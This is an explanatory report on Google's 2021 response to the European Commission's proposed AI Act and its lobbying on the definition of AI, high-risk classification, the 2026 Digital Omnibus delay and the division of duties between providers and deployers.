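# Google's 2021 Feedback on the Proposed EU AI Act

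## The 2021 proposal and Google's reply to it

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the first draft on 21 April 2021 as COM(2021) 206 (the 2021 proposal) and invited comments through its "Have your say" website. Google submitted a 13-page response that summer (the 2021 filing). The European Parliament and the Council adopted the Act in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Before its adoption, companies, rights groups and legislators disagreed about which AI the law should cover, who should be responsible for complying when several firms contribute to one product, and whether the law should set separate duties for general-purpose AI, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. Google lobbied on these questions for several years, and the 2021 filing is one of several papers it produced.

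### How the EU makes a law

Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, the Commission drafts a law, which the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, then amend with equal powers. Each settles on its own version, and their negotiators work out a common text with the Commission in talks called trilogues. The law passes only if both Parliament and the Council adopt that text. The Commission chose to propose the AI Act as a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the draft justifies this choice by the need for one definition of AI and one set of bans across the Union.

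The feedback period came after the Commission had finished its draft and before Parliament or Council had agreed on amendments. Responses sent in the summer of 2021 therefore addressed a complete text, and their most important readers were the people about to amend it. Respondents understood this. For example, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of 45 digital rights organisations, sent its comments to the Commission but addressed the recommendations in its *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021) to Parliament and Council.

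The Italian social democrat Brando Benifei became the Parliament's lead negotiator on the proposal in June 2021, according to *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing for members of the Parliament (Madiega, 2021). That month Portugal, which then chaired the Council, circulated a progress report. National governments generally supported the proposal's aims but had questions about its definition of an AI system, its scope and its requirements for high-risk systems. Some governments therefore already had doubts about the definition when companies complained about it that summer.

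Before the 2021 proposal, the Commission had consulted the public between February and June 2020 on a White Paper that set out options for regulating AI. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023), an academic analysis of that consultation, counted 1,216 contributions. Google's ran to 45 pages, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Urges EU to Use Current Laws, Not New Ones, to Regulate* (2020). Lobbying continued up to the trilogues. In July 2023 the technology trade association CCIA Europe (2023) sent the negotiators its recommendations, complaining that Parliament and Council had both departed from the Commission's original focus on high-risk uses.

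### Four levels of risk

The Commission attached duties to the uses of AI rather than to particular techniques. Image recognition in a police camera might be banned, while the same method in an app that identifies garden plants would carry no new duties. The rules for a system therefore depended largely on its intended purpose, which is the use its provider specifies. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

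Madiega described four levels. The Commission wanted to prohibit a few practices outright as an unacceptable risk:

- manipulation of people through harmful "subliminal techniques";
- exploitation of groups who are vulnerable through age or disability;
- social scoring by or for public authorities;
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places, such as live facial recognition, with exceptions for certain searches and serious threats.

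The next tier was high-risk systems, which companies could sell only after meeting a set of requirements. Below them were limited-risk systems, such as chatbots and software that generates deepfakes. The rules for these required little more than making sure people knew that they were dealing with a machine or looking at a synthetic image. All other systems counted as low or minimal risk. Their providers had no new obligations, though the Commission hoped that they would sign up to voluntary codes of conduct.

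A system could be high-risk in two ways. First, it could be a product that EU safety law already covered, such as a toy, lift or medical device, or a safety component of such a product. (The Commission planned to apply the requirements to cars and aircraft later, through those sectors' own rules.) Second, it could serve a purpose listed in Annex III of the proposal, which covered eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The Commission could have updated the list without a new law.

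Suppose a company sold software that ranks job applicants. Employment is on the list, so the company, as provider, would have had to manage the system's risks, test it, control the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and records, give the employer adequate information, and design the system so that a human could oversee it. It would also have had to make the software accurate, robust and secure. The system would then have needed a conformity assessment, a formal check that it met these requirements. In most Annex III areas, the provider could do this check itself. The company would then have had to put the CE mark on the system, as manufacturers do with toys, and enter it in an EU database before bringing it to market. The employer, whom the 2021 proposal called the "user" and the final Act calls the deployer, would also have had duties.

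The proposal required an outside assessment for biometric identification systems and for products such as medical devices that already needed one. Providers could show compliance more easily by following harmonised European standards, because authorities would presume that a system built to them complied, but those standards did not yet exist. For the most serious infringements, the Commission proposed fines of up to €30 million or 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that was higher, as it would be for a company of Google's size.

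### How much AI would be high-risk

The proposal's overall burden depended on how many AI systems were classified as high-risk. *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'*, a WIRED article (Johnson, 2021), reported that the Commission's impact assessment put the share at 5 to 15 percent of AI. That range was more an assumption than a measurement. In a critique of the impact assessment, the German conservative MEP Axel Voss (2022) quoted the Commission's supporting study, which assumed in its cost estimates that high-risk systems made up 10 percent of AI investment but described the actual proportion as "unknown".

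Estimates of the proposal's cost differed. Johnson reported a Commission estimate of around €10,000 for a single AI project, and a prediction that the global AI industry would pay €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion a year by 2025. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from large technology firms, expected European businesses to pay more than €10 billion a year by 2025. It expected some small and medium-sized companies to face costs of up to €400,000.

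Much of the gap came from the cost of setting up a quality management system, the internal procedures by which a firm documents and controls its work. Ben Mueller, who wrote the think tank's study, had included this cost. Commission staff had left it out, reasoning that most companies making AI already have such a system. Meeri Haataja, who runs a Finnish AI start-up, and the technology ethicist Joanna Bryson broadly sided with the Commission. They put the cost of meeting the human oversight requirements at roughly €13,000 per system and accused the think tank of picking the most alarming number in an EU report. Voss disagreed, arguing that start-ups and other newcomers would have to build a quality management system from nothing before they could enter the market. That objection has some force for newcomers but much less for Google, which is the kind of established company the Commission's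 staff had in mind.

Mueller and his critics agreed that the answer depended on the fraction of systems that regulators would treat as high-risk. Mueller told Johnson that the debate came down to this fraction, and Bryson doubted that every company producing risk would end up in that category. A firm unsure of its classification could not work out its costs, which helps to explain why so many businesses focused their comments on definitions.

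### Who answered, and what they wanted

The consultation drew 304 responses, far more than other EU technology bills had attracted, according to the technology news site Tech Monitor. It closed on 6 August 2021, according to *EU proposed Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a notice from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, though Johnson gave 8 August. Belgium supplied the most comments, followed by France, Germany and the United States. Belgium probably led partly because many European associations have offices in Brussels.

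Most responses came from organisations, though some citizens also wrote in. Johnson found that the organisations included professional bodies for radiologists and oncologists, unions of Irish and German educators, and industrial companies such as Nokia, Philips, Siemens and BMW. The European Evangelical Alliance asked the Commission to treat AI for "transhumanism" as high-risk. Facebook, Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, OpenAI, Twilio and Workday responded from the United States.

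Businesses tended to find the draft too strict, though few opposed it in principle. Microsoft's *A Balancing Act* (2021) endorsed the direction of the law but warned that overly prescriptive rules could hold back innovation. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a trade association for the digital industry, called the focus on high-risk uses the right approach, but objected that the definition of AI covered quite basic algorithms and would leave firms unsure whether the law applied to ordinary software. Equifax and Mastercard did not want every system that judges creditworthiness to count as high-risk, and Facebook asked whether the ban on subliminal manipulation covered targeted advertising. Annika Linck of the European Digital SME Alliance told Tech Monitor that the Act would rely heavily on technical standards, and that small companies rarely have the time to sit on the committees that write them.

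Rights groups found the draft too weak. EDRi argued that the Commission had applied a product-safety framework to AI, which companies often sell as a service and people can use in many settings. Most of the rules applied only to a narrow set of high-risk systems, and EDRi judged the proposal "designed to enable AI uptake rather than to limit or mitigate its harms". The Commission hardly disputed this description. Its officials had presented the limitation to "minimum necessary requirements" as an advantage because it spared firms needless cost, but EDRi thought this limitation was incompatible with the EU's duty to protect fundamental rights.

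EDRi was particularly concerned that the Act would give people harmed by AI systems no route to redress and would place too few duties on the organisations using such systems. It wanted these organisations to carry out and publish a human rights impact assessment before using any high-risk system, and it called for a complete ban on remote biometric identification in public places. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe wanted outside auditors for every high-risk system because it did not trust profit-oriented businesses to assess their own risks.

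The camps agreed more than their rhetoric suggests about who should do the work. NEC, a Japanese maker of facial recognition systems, also complained that the draft placed too few duties on users. But NEC wanted to reduce the provider's duties, while EDRi wanted to add duties for the user without reducing anyone else's.

### The 2021 filing

Google was among the businesses that responded. This account of its response relies on Johnson's WIRED report of 1 September 2021, not on the filing itself. Johnson described two points in the 13-page response. Google asked for a new definition to distinguish the "deployer" of an AI system from its provider, distributor and importer, so that a business that modified a system would be responsible for the modification. It also argued that the creators of general-purpose AI would find it difficult or impossible to comply with the rules as drafted.

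Johnson did not report the day Google filed, how it organised its 13 pages, or which parts of the proposal it welcomed. Other documents are a poor guide to these details. Microsoft's praise for the draft is evidence only of Microsoft's views, and Google's 2020 response to the White Paper predates the text of the law by almost a year.

Johnson also wrote in WIRED that Google's definition could place "liability" for modifications on whoever makes them, a word that needs careful reading. The 2021 proposal dealt with compliance, that is, who must document, test and register a system, and who risks a fine. The Commission planned to address compensation for people harmed by AI separately, at a later date. Google's request most likely concerned the duties under the Act, although a court might well consider those duties when deciding who should pay for an injury.

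DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sent its own comments. Johnson listed it with IBM and Microsoft among the developers of general-purpose systems that suggested changes to account for AI with many uses. DeepMind evidently raised the same subject as Google, but Johnson did not describe its proposal, so it is unclear whether the two companies asked for the same solution.

Google did discuss the proposal in its own words in another paper, *Consultation on the inception impact assessment for adapting liability rules*, which comments on the Commission's plan to revise the rules on compensation. The paper is undated but refers to the "recently proposed AI Act". Google opposed strict liability for software, which would make developers pay for harm even when they were not at fault, and cited the AI Act as a reason to wait. It argued that the new duties on high-risk systems would deal with many of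 the problems the Commission had identified. Documentation and transparency in particular, it said, should make it easier for victims to prove what went wrong, which would remove most of the case for changing the burden of proof.

This is friendlier to the Act than the complaints Johnson reported, though a company arguing against one law has good reason to praise another. The liability paper also includes an example that makes a similar point to the request about modifications. Someone uses an automatic translation system to translate medical advice, which the developer never intended it to do, and the translation is wrong. Google thought it would be misplaced to hold the developer responsible.

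## What counts as AI, and which uses count as high-risk

The duties for high-risk systems would not apply to a program that fell outside the law's definition of AI, or to an AI system whose purpose the law did not treat as high-risk. Google had commented on both the definition and the high-risk category in 2020, before the Commission drafted the law.

### The definition in the 2021 proposal

Article 3(1) of the 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software that is developed with at least one technique listed in Annex I and generates outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) summarises the listed techniques as machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, and statistical approaches. The logic-based methods included expert systems, which apply rules that specialists have written down.

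A credit score shows how far this reached. Suppose a bank has records of past borrowers and knows which of them repaid. It fits a logistic regression, a technique much older than the current wave of AI, to estimate the probability p that a new applicant will default:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + …

The x's are facts about the applicant, such as income and the number of missed payments. The fitting procedure finds the weights (b0, b1 and so on) that best match what past borrowers did. The bank then converts p into a score, and anyone with the weights could work out the result on a pocket calculator.

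The bank's program counted as AI under the 2021 proposal because it uses regression, a statistical approach, to produce a prediction for an objective the bank set. It is arguably machine learning too, since its weights come from examples with known outcomes. Even a loan officer's rules of thumb, typed in as if-then conditions, might have qualified as an expert system, and therefore as AI.

### Google's objection and Bryson's

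Google had already objected to a broad definition of AI in May 2020, in its response to the Commission's White Paper. The paper, published that February, loosely described AI as technologies that combine data, algorithms and computing power. Google wrote that this definition "effectively puts all contemporary software potentially in scope", according to Rappler, and asked for a narrower one to avoid over-regulation. Insurance Journal also quoted Google's view that many existing regulations are technology-neutral and so broad enough to apply to AI, and that legislators should fill any specific gaps with rules that build on them.

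It is less clear whether Google repeated the complaint in the 2021 filing, since neither of the two points that Johnson described in WIRED concerned the definition of AI. Other respondents did make the argument that summer. The European AI Forum, a group of national AI associations from countries including Germany, France and Poland, called the definition too broad in its *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021).

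The criticism of the definition's wording had merit, but it does not show that the Act would have over-regulated software. Most software that met the 2021 definition would have counted as minimal risk and had no new duties. The broad definition would mainly have created uncertainty and paperwork, because firms would have had to check ordinary programs against the bans and the high-risk list before they could ignore the Act.

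Joanna Bryson, the technology ethicist who had defended the Commission's cost estimates, started from a premise close to Google's but reached the opposite conclusion. In her own response to the White Paper, *Regulating AI as a pervasive technology* (2020), she called it a myth that AI is something other than software. If that is right, a law cannot separate "real" AI from mere software, because there is no line between them. In a March 2022 WIRED essay, which the Hertie School, her university, summarised in *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition for EU digital law*, she objected to proposals to cover only "complex" machine learning, or reasoning that people ordinarily regard as intelligent. Consequential systems could then escape oversight, she argued, though she did not want an unlimited definition either.

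The credit score illustrates her concern. An applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses is harmed just as much whether the bank used a regression or a neural network. A technical test also gives companies a reason to describe their products as simple.

### From the Council's text to the guidelines

The Council narrowed the definition in December 2022. It deleted Annex I, dropped statistical approaches as a separate category, and required a system to operate with "elements of autonomy" and to infer how to reach its objectives through machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based methods. In *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, Schyns (2023) quoted Bryson, who thought the text made it "way too easy to argue at length in court" that a system was not AI and said Google had long advanced exactly this position.

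The Council's change affected the credit score less than that reaction suggests. The bank's program still counted as AI because a recital, part of the explanatory preamble, named logistic regression as a machine learning technique. The loan officer's if-then list was more likely to fall outside the definition.

Google's part in the change is hard to isolate because many others also wanted a narrower definition. National governments had questioned the definition by June 2021, and the US government criticised it as "over-inclusive" in a paper sent to the Council's Czech presidency in September 2022. Schyns found that Google had more recorded meetings about AI with members of the European Parliament than any other organisation, 28 out of 1,012 by mid-January 2023, although most members could choose whether to report their meetings. These meetings are evidence of access to Parliament, but they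 do not establish who persuaded the Council, whose members rarely disclose such contacts.

The final Act has no list of techniques. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with varying levels of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" (quoted in Linklaters, *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*). The system "may" adapt after deployment but does not have to, so a model with fixed weights can qualify. Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

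The final Act therefore doesn't cover the if-then list. It appears to cover the regression because, although bank staff choose which facts to consider, the procedure derives the weights from data.

The Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind courts, made this answer less certain. They treated learning from labelled examples as a form of inference, which favours including the score. But they excluded some systems that can infer yet do not go beyond "basic data processing", and that passage mentioned linear and logistic regression as established methods of optimisation. A lender could cite it to argue that its credit score is not AI. The argument has an obvious weakness, because the legislators named credit scoring as a high-risk use, and it would be odd for them to exclude one of the standard ways of doing it.

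The law firm Linklaters called the definition opaque and wrote that the guidelines "muddy the waters further". The Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the definition means, but until it does, Bryson's prediction of long arguments over whether a system counts as AI seems right.

### Article 6 and the high-risk list

Article 6 of the 2021 proposal defined which AI systems were high-risk. AI in a product met the definition if EU safety law both covered the product and required an outside body to assess it. A toy that its maker could lawfully assess alone was not high-risk merely because it contained AI.

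Under Annex III, a system was high-risk if its intended purpose matched a listed use, regardless of how likely or serious the harm was. The listed uses were narrower than the eight areas they were grouped under. Under essential services, for example, the Commission listed decisions about public benefits, the dispatch of emergency services, and the assessment of people's creditworthiness. It made an exception for small providers that built a credit-scoring system for their own use. Any other bank with a regression-based score would have had to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission could add uses to the list only if they fell within the eight areas and posed at least as much risk as those already listed.

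Google had asked for a more selective approach in a May 2020 blog post, *Responding to the European Commission's AI white paper*. It supported risk-based regulation but wanted a "more carefully nuanced definition" of high-risk applications. It expected that existing regulations would obviously cover most of these applications. For the rest, which it thought would probably be rare, it proposed that companies assess themselves under clear official guidance and face possible scrutiny after launch.

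Google explained its reasoning in a longer paper, *Recommendations for Regulating AI*, which is undated, addresses governments in general, and is separate from the 2021 filing. Google argued there that risk depends more on the precise use than on the sector, and that regulators should weigh the likelihood of harm as well as its severity. For example, police may use AI in their email system, which poses little danger. They may also use facial recognition, but using it to confirm an officer's identity carries different risks from using it to find suspects in a crowd.

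Google also wrote that most jurisdictions already define discrimination in lending, whether a loan officer or an algorithm decides, and that new rules may be unnecessary where such laws give clear guidance. This is a reasonable argument against duplication but a weaker one against Annex III, whose testing and documentation requirements are meant to expose a faulty credit score before a lender uses it to reject anyone. A discrimination claim usually comes after the rejection, from an applicant who may not know how the bank reached its decision.

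By 2022 Google was more worried about what Parliament and the Council might add. Schyns reported, citing documents obtained under freedom of information rules, that Google had told the Commission it feared the two bodies would add more criteria for assessing risk or lengthen the list of high-risk uses.

The final Annex III kept the eight areas but added, among other uses, the pricing of life and health insurance, emotion recognition, and systems meant to influence how people vote. Parliament had also wanted to include the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms, which would probably have covered YouTube, but dropped this in the trilogues.

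### Data, human oversight and source code

The length of the list mattered because the systems on it faced strict requirements. Article 10 of the 2021 proposal called for training data that were "free of errors and complete". Article 14 required human oversight by people who "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of the system, as quoted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). According to *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022), market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police product rules, could gain access to data and source code.

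Johnson's account of the 2021 filing does not mention a request about these requirements, but two of Google's other papers discuss training data. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that Google's 2020 response objected to mandatory requirements for it. *Recommendations for Regulating AI* focused on disclosure of the data rather than its quality. It warned that sharing data sets could conflict with copyright, privacy and contracts with business clients, and that a company building on someone else's open-source model often cannot know where the training data came from.

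Google was also wary of relying on human oversight, because a reviewer can slow a system down, see private information or introduce bias. A rule requiring human approval could even delay an automatic safety override. But Google agreed that anyone who reviews an AI system's output needs thorough training and a deep understanding of its capabilities and limitations, which is close to what the Commission wanted in Article 14.

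Google and Bryson disagreed more sharply about source code. Google argued that disclosing it may give little insight into a decision while exposing the system to abuse and the company to loss of intellectual property. Bryson had asked the Commission in 2020 why code was missing from its list of required documentation. Google's argument is strongest against publishing the code of large neural networks, which explains little on its own. It is weaker against confidential inspection by an authority, and weaker still for the bank's regression, where the formula and its weights explain the score completely.

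The legislators softened all three provisions. In the final Act, data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible", and overseers must "properly" understand the "relevant" capacities and limitations. Authorities can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. Google could welcome each change, but this overlap alone does not show that Google caused them.

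### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A broader change weakened the automatic link between Annex III and high-risk status. The Council proposed in 2022 to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, and Parliament wanted to count only systems that posed a significant risk. The final Act, which the European Union (2024) published in its Official Journal that July, combines these ideas in Article 6(3). A system with a purpose in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It can qualify if it is meant to do one of the following:

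- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that falls under Annex III.

The exemption reflects a point similar to Google's about the police email system, that a system's area of use does not determine its risk. It also resembles the self-assessment Google proposed in 2020, because the provider decides whether its system qualifies. The provider must document its reasoning and, under the Act as adopted in 2024, register the system in the EU database. The scholarly chapter *The European Union's AI Act* criticises the Act more generally for leaving critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate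 oversight. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on classification cover the exemption's conditions in more detail.

A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption and is always high-risk if its purpose is in Annex III. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Credit scoring is profiling, so the bank cannot use Article 6(3), however simple its regression. The bank could use a separate program to sort loan applications by type without high-risk duties, as long as the program did not evaluate the applicants.

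Whether the Act's requirements apply to the credit score depends almost entirely on the definition of AI. If the regression is an AI system, it is high-risk. If the passage in the 2025 guidelines excludes it from the definition, the requirements do not apply, although the effect on the applicant is the same.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems before they took effect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Parliament and the Council adopted the part on AI as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026 according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for Annex III systems were due to apply. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to National Law Review,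 which lists credit assessment among the uses affected. For AI in products such as medical devices, the law firm VdA gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

The official reason was that companies should have standards and guidelines before they had to comply. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reported that work on the European standards was still under way. The difficulty was real, because firms still lacked the full set of harmonised standards in 2026.

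In *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl compared the Commission's proposals with the lobbying papers of technology companies and trade associations. They concluded that the Commission had adopted key industry messages. The delay closely matches what industry requested. The trade associations CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE had both asked for a wait of at least 12 months after standards or guidance became available, and Meta had called for a pause.

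Google is not among the companies quoted on the delay. The only request about the AI Act that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote from Google concerns Article 10(5), which let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when they needed it to detect and correct bias. Google wanted to extend this permission to all AI systems and general-purpose models, arguing that developers could then reduce discrimination in systems of any risk class. The campaigners replied that such corrections often fail and give companies a reason to collect more sensitive data. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the final Omnibus extends the legal basis for "certain bias-detection processing", so Google's request succeeded at least in part. The update also lists new prohibited uses among the changes, so the Omnibus did not only relax the rules.

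The campaigners' comparison shows that industry asked for much of what the Commission proposed, but not that the Commission acted because of those requests. Some governments wanted similar changes. Euronews (2025) reported that France and Germany supported the simplification plan, and heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* described a German proposal to delay the high-risk rules by one year. But companies also lobby governments. Google sent the German government a paper in August 2025 on loosening data protection rules, and its entry in the Bundestag lobby register (2026) lists streamlining existing digital laws as an aim.

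The Business and Human Rights Centre, which tracks companies' human rights conduct, invited the companies and associations to answer the January analysis. It lists no response from Google, Meta or Microsoft. It reports that CCIA declined to comment and that DIGITALEUROPE rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's claims, but in connection with a later publication on a different law, the proposed Digital Fairness Act.

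## Who carries the duties when a system changes hands

Once a system counts as high-risk, someone has to test, document and register it. For a lift or a toy, that is the manufacturer. With AI, it is less clear who is responsible, because one company often builds a general tool and another adapts it for a purpose the first may never hear about.

Suppose a cloud company sells access to a text model that can summarise, translate and compare documents. A recruitment firm with thirty employees buys access, trains the model further on its past placements, and uses it under the firm's own name to rank job applicants for clients. Hiring is on the Annex III list of high-risk uses, but the cloud company never mentioned hiring in anything it wrote about the model.

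### Providers and users in the 2021 proposal

Article 16 of the European Commission's 2021 proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)*, placed nearly all the duties on the provider. The provider had to have the system assessed before sale, keep any logs it controlled, correct or withdraw the system if it broke the rules, and prove compliance whenever an authority asked.

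Article 29 required much less of the user. A user had to follow the provider's instructions, use relevant input data where it controlled that data, monitor the system, and keep any logs it held. If it saw a serious risk, it had to stop using the system and tell the provider or distributor. The user did not have to test the system for discrimination or tell job applicants that software was ranking them.

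Article 28 dealt with systems that change hands. A distributor, importer, user or anyone else took on the provider's duties by doing one of the following:

- selling a high-risk system, or putting it into service, under their own name or trademark;
- changing the intended purpose of a high-risk system already on the market;
- making a substantial modification to a high-risk system, meaning a later change that affects its compliance or its intended purpose.

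Under the Commission's proposal, a system's original provider legally stopped being a provider if the system's purpose changed or it was substantially modified, but not if it was only rebranded.

The recruitment firm's duties depended on what it had bought. If the cloud company had sold it a finished tool for ranking applicants, the cloud company would have been the provider of a high-risk system. Training the tool further would probably have counted as a substantial modification by the firm, since it could alter the tool's accuracy. The firm would then have taken over every duty in Article 16, and Article 28 did not require the cloud company to help.

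But the Article 28 rules on changed purposes and modifications covered only systems that were already high-risk, and the cloud company's general text model was not. The firm was most likely a provider anyway, because Article 3(2) defined providers to include anyone who develops an AI system to put it into service under their own name. The firm would have had all the provider's duties, and the cloud company would have had none under the high-risk rules.

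The proposal was less clear about a firm that fed CVs into the unmodified model. Such a firm had not obviously developed anything, and it had changed the purpose of a system that was not high-risk to begin with. The law firm Hogan Lovells raised this type of case in its response to the consultation, noting that recital 60 encouraged the developers of such tools to "cooperate, as appropriate" with providers and users, but that no article required them to.

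### What Google's "deployer" would have added

In its 2021 filing, Google wanted a separate definition of "deployer" to make businesses responsible for their own changes to a system. Microsoft recommended something similar, according to Johnson.

For systems that were already high-risk, Article 28 gave Google most of what it asked for and arguably more, since it released the original provider completely. Google's request would have added more where the original system was not high-risk, as with the text model. A rule that made the deployer responsible for any change, including a new use, could have covered the firm that fed CVs into an unmodified model. The cloud company would also have known that a customer's decision could not make it the provider of a hiring system. This protection mattered to Google, which argued in the same filing that makers of general-purpose AI could hardly comply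 with the draft.

Google's version may also have divided responsibility differently. Article 28 transferred all the provider's duties to whoever made the change. According to Johnson's summary, Google wanted to transfer responsibility for the modification itself. Suppose the firm's system ranks women too low. The cause might be the past placements on which the firm trained the model, or the much larger body of text on which the cloud company had trained it earlier. Under Article 28, an authority could have held the firm responsible for the whole system without determining the cause. Under a rule limited to modifications, it might have had to work out whose training caused the problem, which is often difficult. Johnson did not quote Google's proposed definition, so it is unclear whether Google intended to divide responsibility this way.

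Other business groups objected to the same division of duties. DIGITALEUROPE wrote in August 2021 that only the user, who controls the system in practice, can manage many of the duties, and that even a careful provider cannot foresee every use. CIPL (2021), a think tank on data policy, thought the definition of "provider" was so broad that it risked placing the same burdens on very different contributors. NEC similarly complained that the draft required too little of users.

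The *Joint Letter on AI Proposal* (2021), which the Polish employers' association ZPP posted that October, gave an example similar to the recruitment case. A company publishes an open tool for detecting deepfakes, and the police start using it. The letter argued that the company might then fall under the high-risk rules without knowing about the police use or having the means to comply. The Commission could have answered that intended purpose depends on what the provider specifies, so the company would not normally be responsible for police use it had not been told about. But the draft did not state this directly for general tools.

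### The meeting of March 2021

At a closed meeting in March 2021, before the proposal came out, Commission officials asked Google how the responsibilities of providers and users should differ. Google's lobbyists answered that users should "bear the obligation not to discriminate" and should have to make sure that they understood a system and used it lawfully. Fanta reported the exchange in *Google tells EU that users bear responsibility for discrimination*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org based on minutes released under freedom of information law.

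The lobbyists also said that the risks of AI "should not be over-emphasized" and that regulators should consider what society loses by not using it. They warned that the Commission's planned law on AI liability could create "disincentives to innovation". But when officials from the office of Didier Reynders, the justice commissioner, asked about emotion recognition, Google called its use in job interviews "highly sensitive" and said it would need strong safeguards.

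When Fanta asked for comment, however, Google said it took guarding against discriminatory systems "incredibly seriously". A spokesperson added that companies, governments and other organisations had a clear responsibility not to build technology that is or could be discriminatory.

The two statements are barely compatible. Google may have meant that developers have an ethical responsibility while the legal duty should fall on users. This would match existing law in one respect, since European employers already may not discriminate in hiring, whatever software they use. But the Commission was writing a product law, which is meant to stop faulty products before anyone uses them. If only users had a legal duty not to discriminate, a developer could sell a biased ranking tool and leave its customers to discover the bias.

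### Who knows the use, and who can repair the model

The best argument for Google's position is that the recruitment firm makes choices the cloud company doesn't see, and each can make the ranking fair or unfair. The firm decides which vacancies to fill, which past placements to train on, how low a score leads to rejection, and whether a person reads the rejected applications. If the cloud company had to answer for every possible use, it would need to test the model for hiring, exam marking, credit and much else, or forbid those uses. Google (2023) made this argument in a lobbying paper, writing that safety and the effect on fundamental rights "depend on the specific use".

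Independent researchers accept part of this. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write that a model's developer cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only once someone has built the model into a particular product, so some risk management has to happen in use. But they also point out that developers usually have more expertise and money, and that some problems are easier to solve in the model. For example, fixing a model once so that it doesn't reproduce sensitive training data is more reliable than having each customer build a safeguard. They add that software suppliers in the United States have sometimes pushed risk management onto end users who had little practical control.

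The strongest objection to Google's position is that the recruitment firm may be responsible for something it cannot inspect or repair. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues studied almost exactly this case in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). They worked with software developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's requirements into a checklist for a hypothetical recruitment system built on another company's language models. In their design, software extracts the facts from each CV and job description, turns both into vectors (lists of numbers), scores how well they match, and produces a shortlist. A human recruiter makes the final decision.

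A common way to calculate the score is cosine similarity. If u is the vector for the CV and v the vector for the job, then

score = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A score close to 1 means the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, which the system treats as a good match. The recruitment firm can calculate this score itself, but it can't easily explain why the model gave a particular CV the vector u, because that depends on the supplier's training data and weights.

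Punzi and colleagues conclude that the firm building the system may lack the technical information it needs to prove compliance, and that this makes it harder for the deployer to oversee the system. Open models do not fully solve the problem, because their inner workings are hard to interpret even when anyone can download them. The study analyses legal duties and a simplified example, so it does not measure how often firms fail to get the information.

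The firm can detect some kinds of bias without access to the model by submitting the same CV under a man's and a woman's name and comparing the scores. Fixing the bias is harder. Further training may reduce it, but a firm of thirty people has little chance of persuading a cloud company to retrain the underlying model, and may have to switch supplier instead.

Neither side's argument supports giving all the duties to one party. The firm should answer for how it uses the model, but it can do so only if the supplier gives it enough information. Google had apparently suggested something similar, since the New Statesman described a later French proposal as requiring general-purpose providers to inform downstream providers "in the way that Google suggested".

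### Deployers in the final Act

The final Act uses Google's word, "deployer", where the 2021 proposal used "user". Parliament made the change in its 2023 amendments, and the negotiators kept it. The definition hardly changed. Article 3(4) of the proposal covered any person, company or public body "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reproduces the final version. Apart from the new term, the legislators only replaced "any" with "a" and removed a comma.

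"Deployer" is clearer than "user", which could suggest a consumer or even the job applicant. But the change does not achieve what Google wanted, because the definition covers someone who uses a system and does not mention modifications. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes a provider, as in the 2021 proposal.

Article 25 fills the gap in the old Article 28 by also covering anyone who changes the purpose of a system that is not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. The firm that feeds CVs into an unmodified text system is therefore now that system's provider. The firm in the main example is also a provider, because it built its own ranking system on the cloud company's model, and it is the deployer as well, because its staff use the system.

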